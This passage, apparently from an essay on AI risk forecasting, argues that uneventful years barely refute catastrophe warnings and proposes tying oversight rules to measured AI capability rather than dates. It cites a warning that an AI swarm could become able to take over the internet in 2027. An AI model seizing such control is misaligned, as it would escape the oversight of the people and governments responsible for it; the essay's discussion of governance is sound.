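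Their conclusion would be too strong. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or zero. Ten safe years should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. But this also makes such warnings very hard to refute, which is a fair reason to be impatient with them. Amodei's warning has the same weakness. He wrote that a swarm could become capable of taking over the internet between March and September 2027, so a quiet year would not prove him wrong.

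Warnings would stay credible better if they were tied to measurements rather than dates. For example, a government could announce that it will require independent approval for further automated research once AI completes half of a company's research work with only broad supervision. If AI never reaches that level, the requirement never takes effect, and there is no missed deadline to explain.
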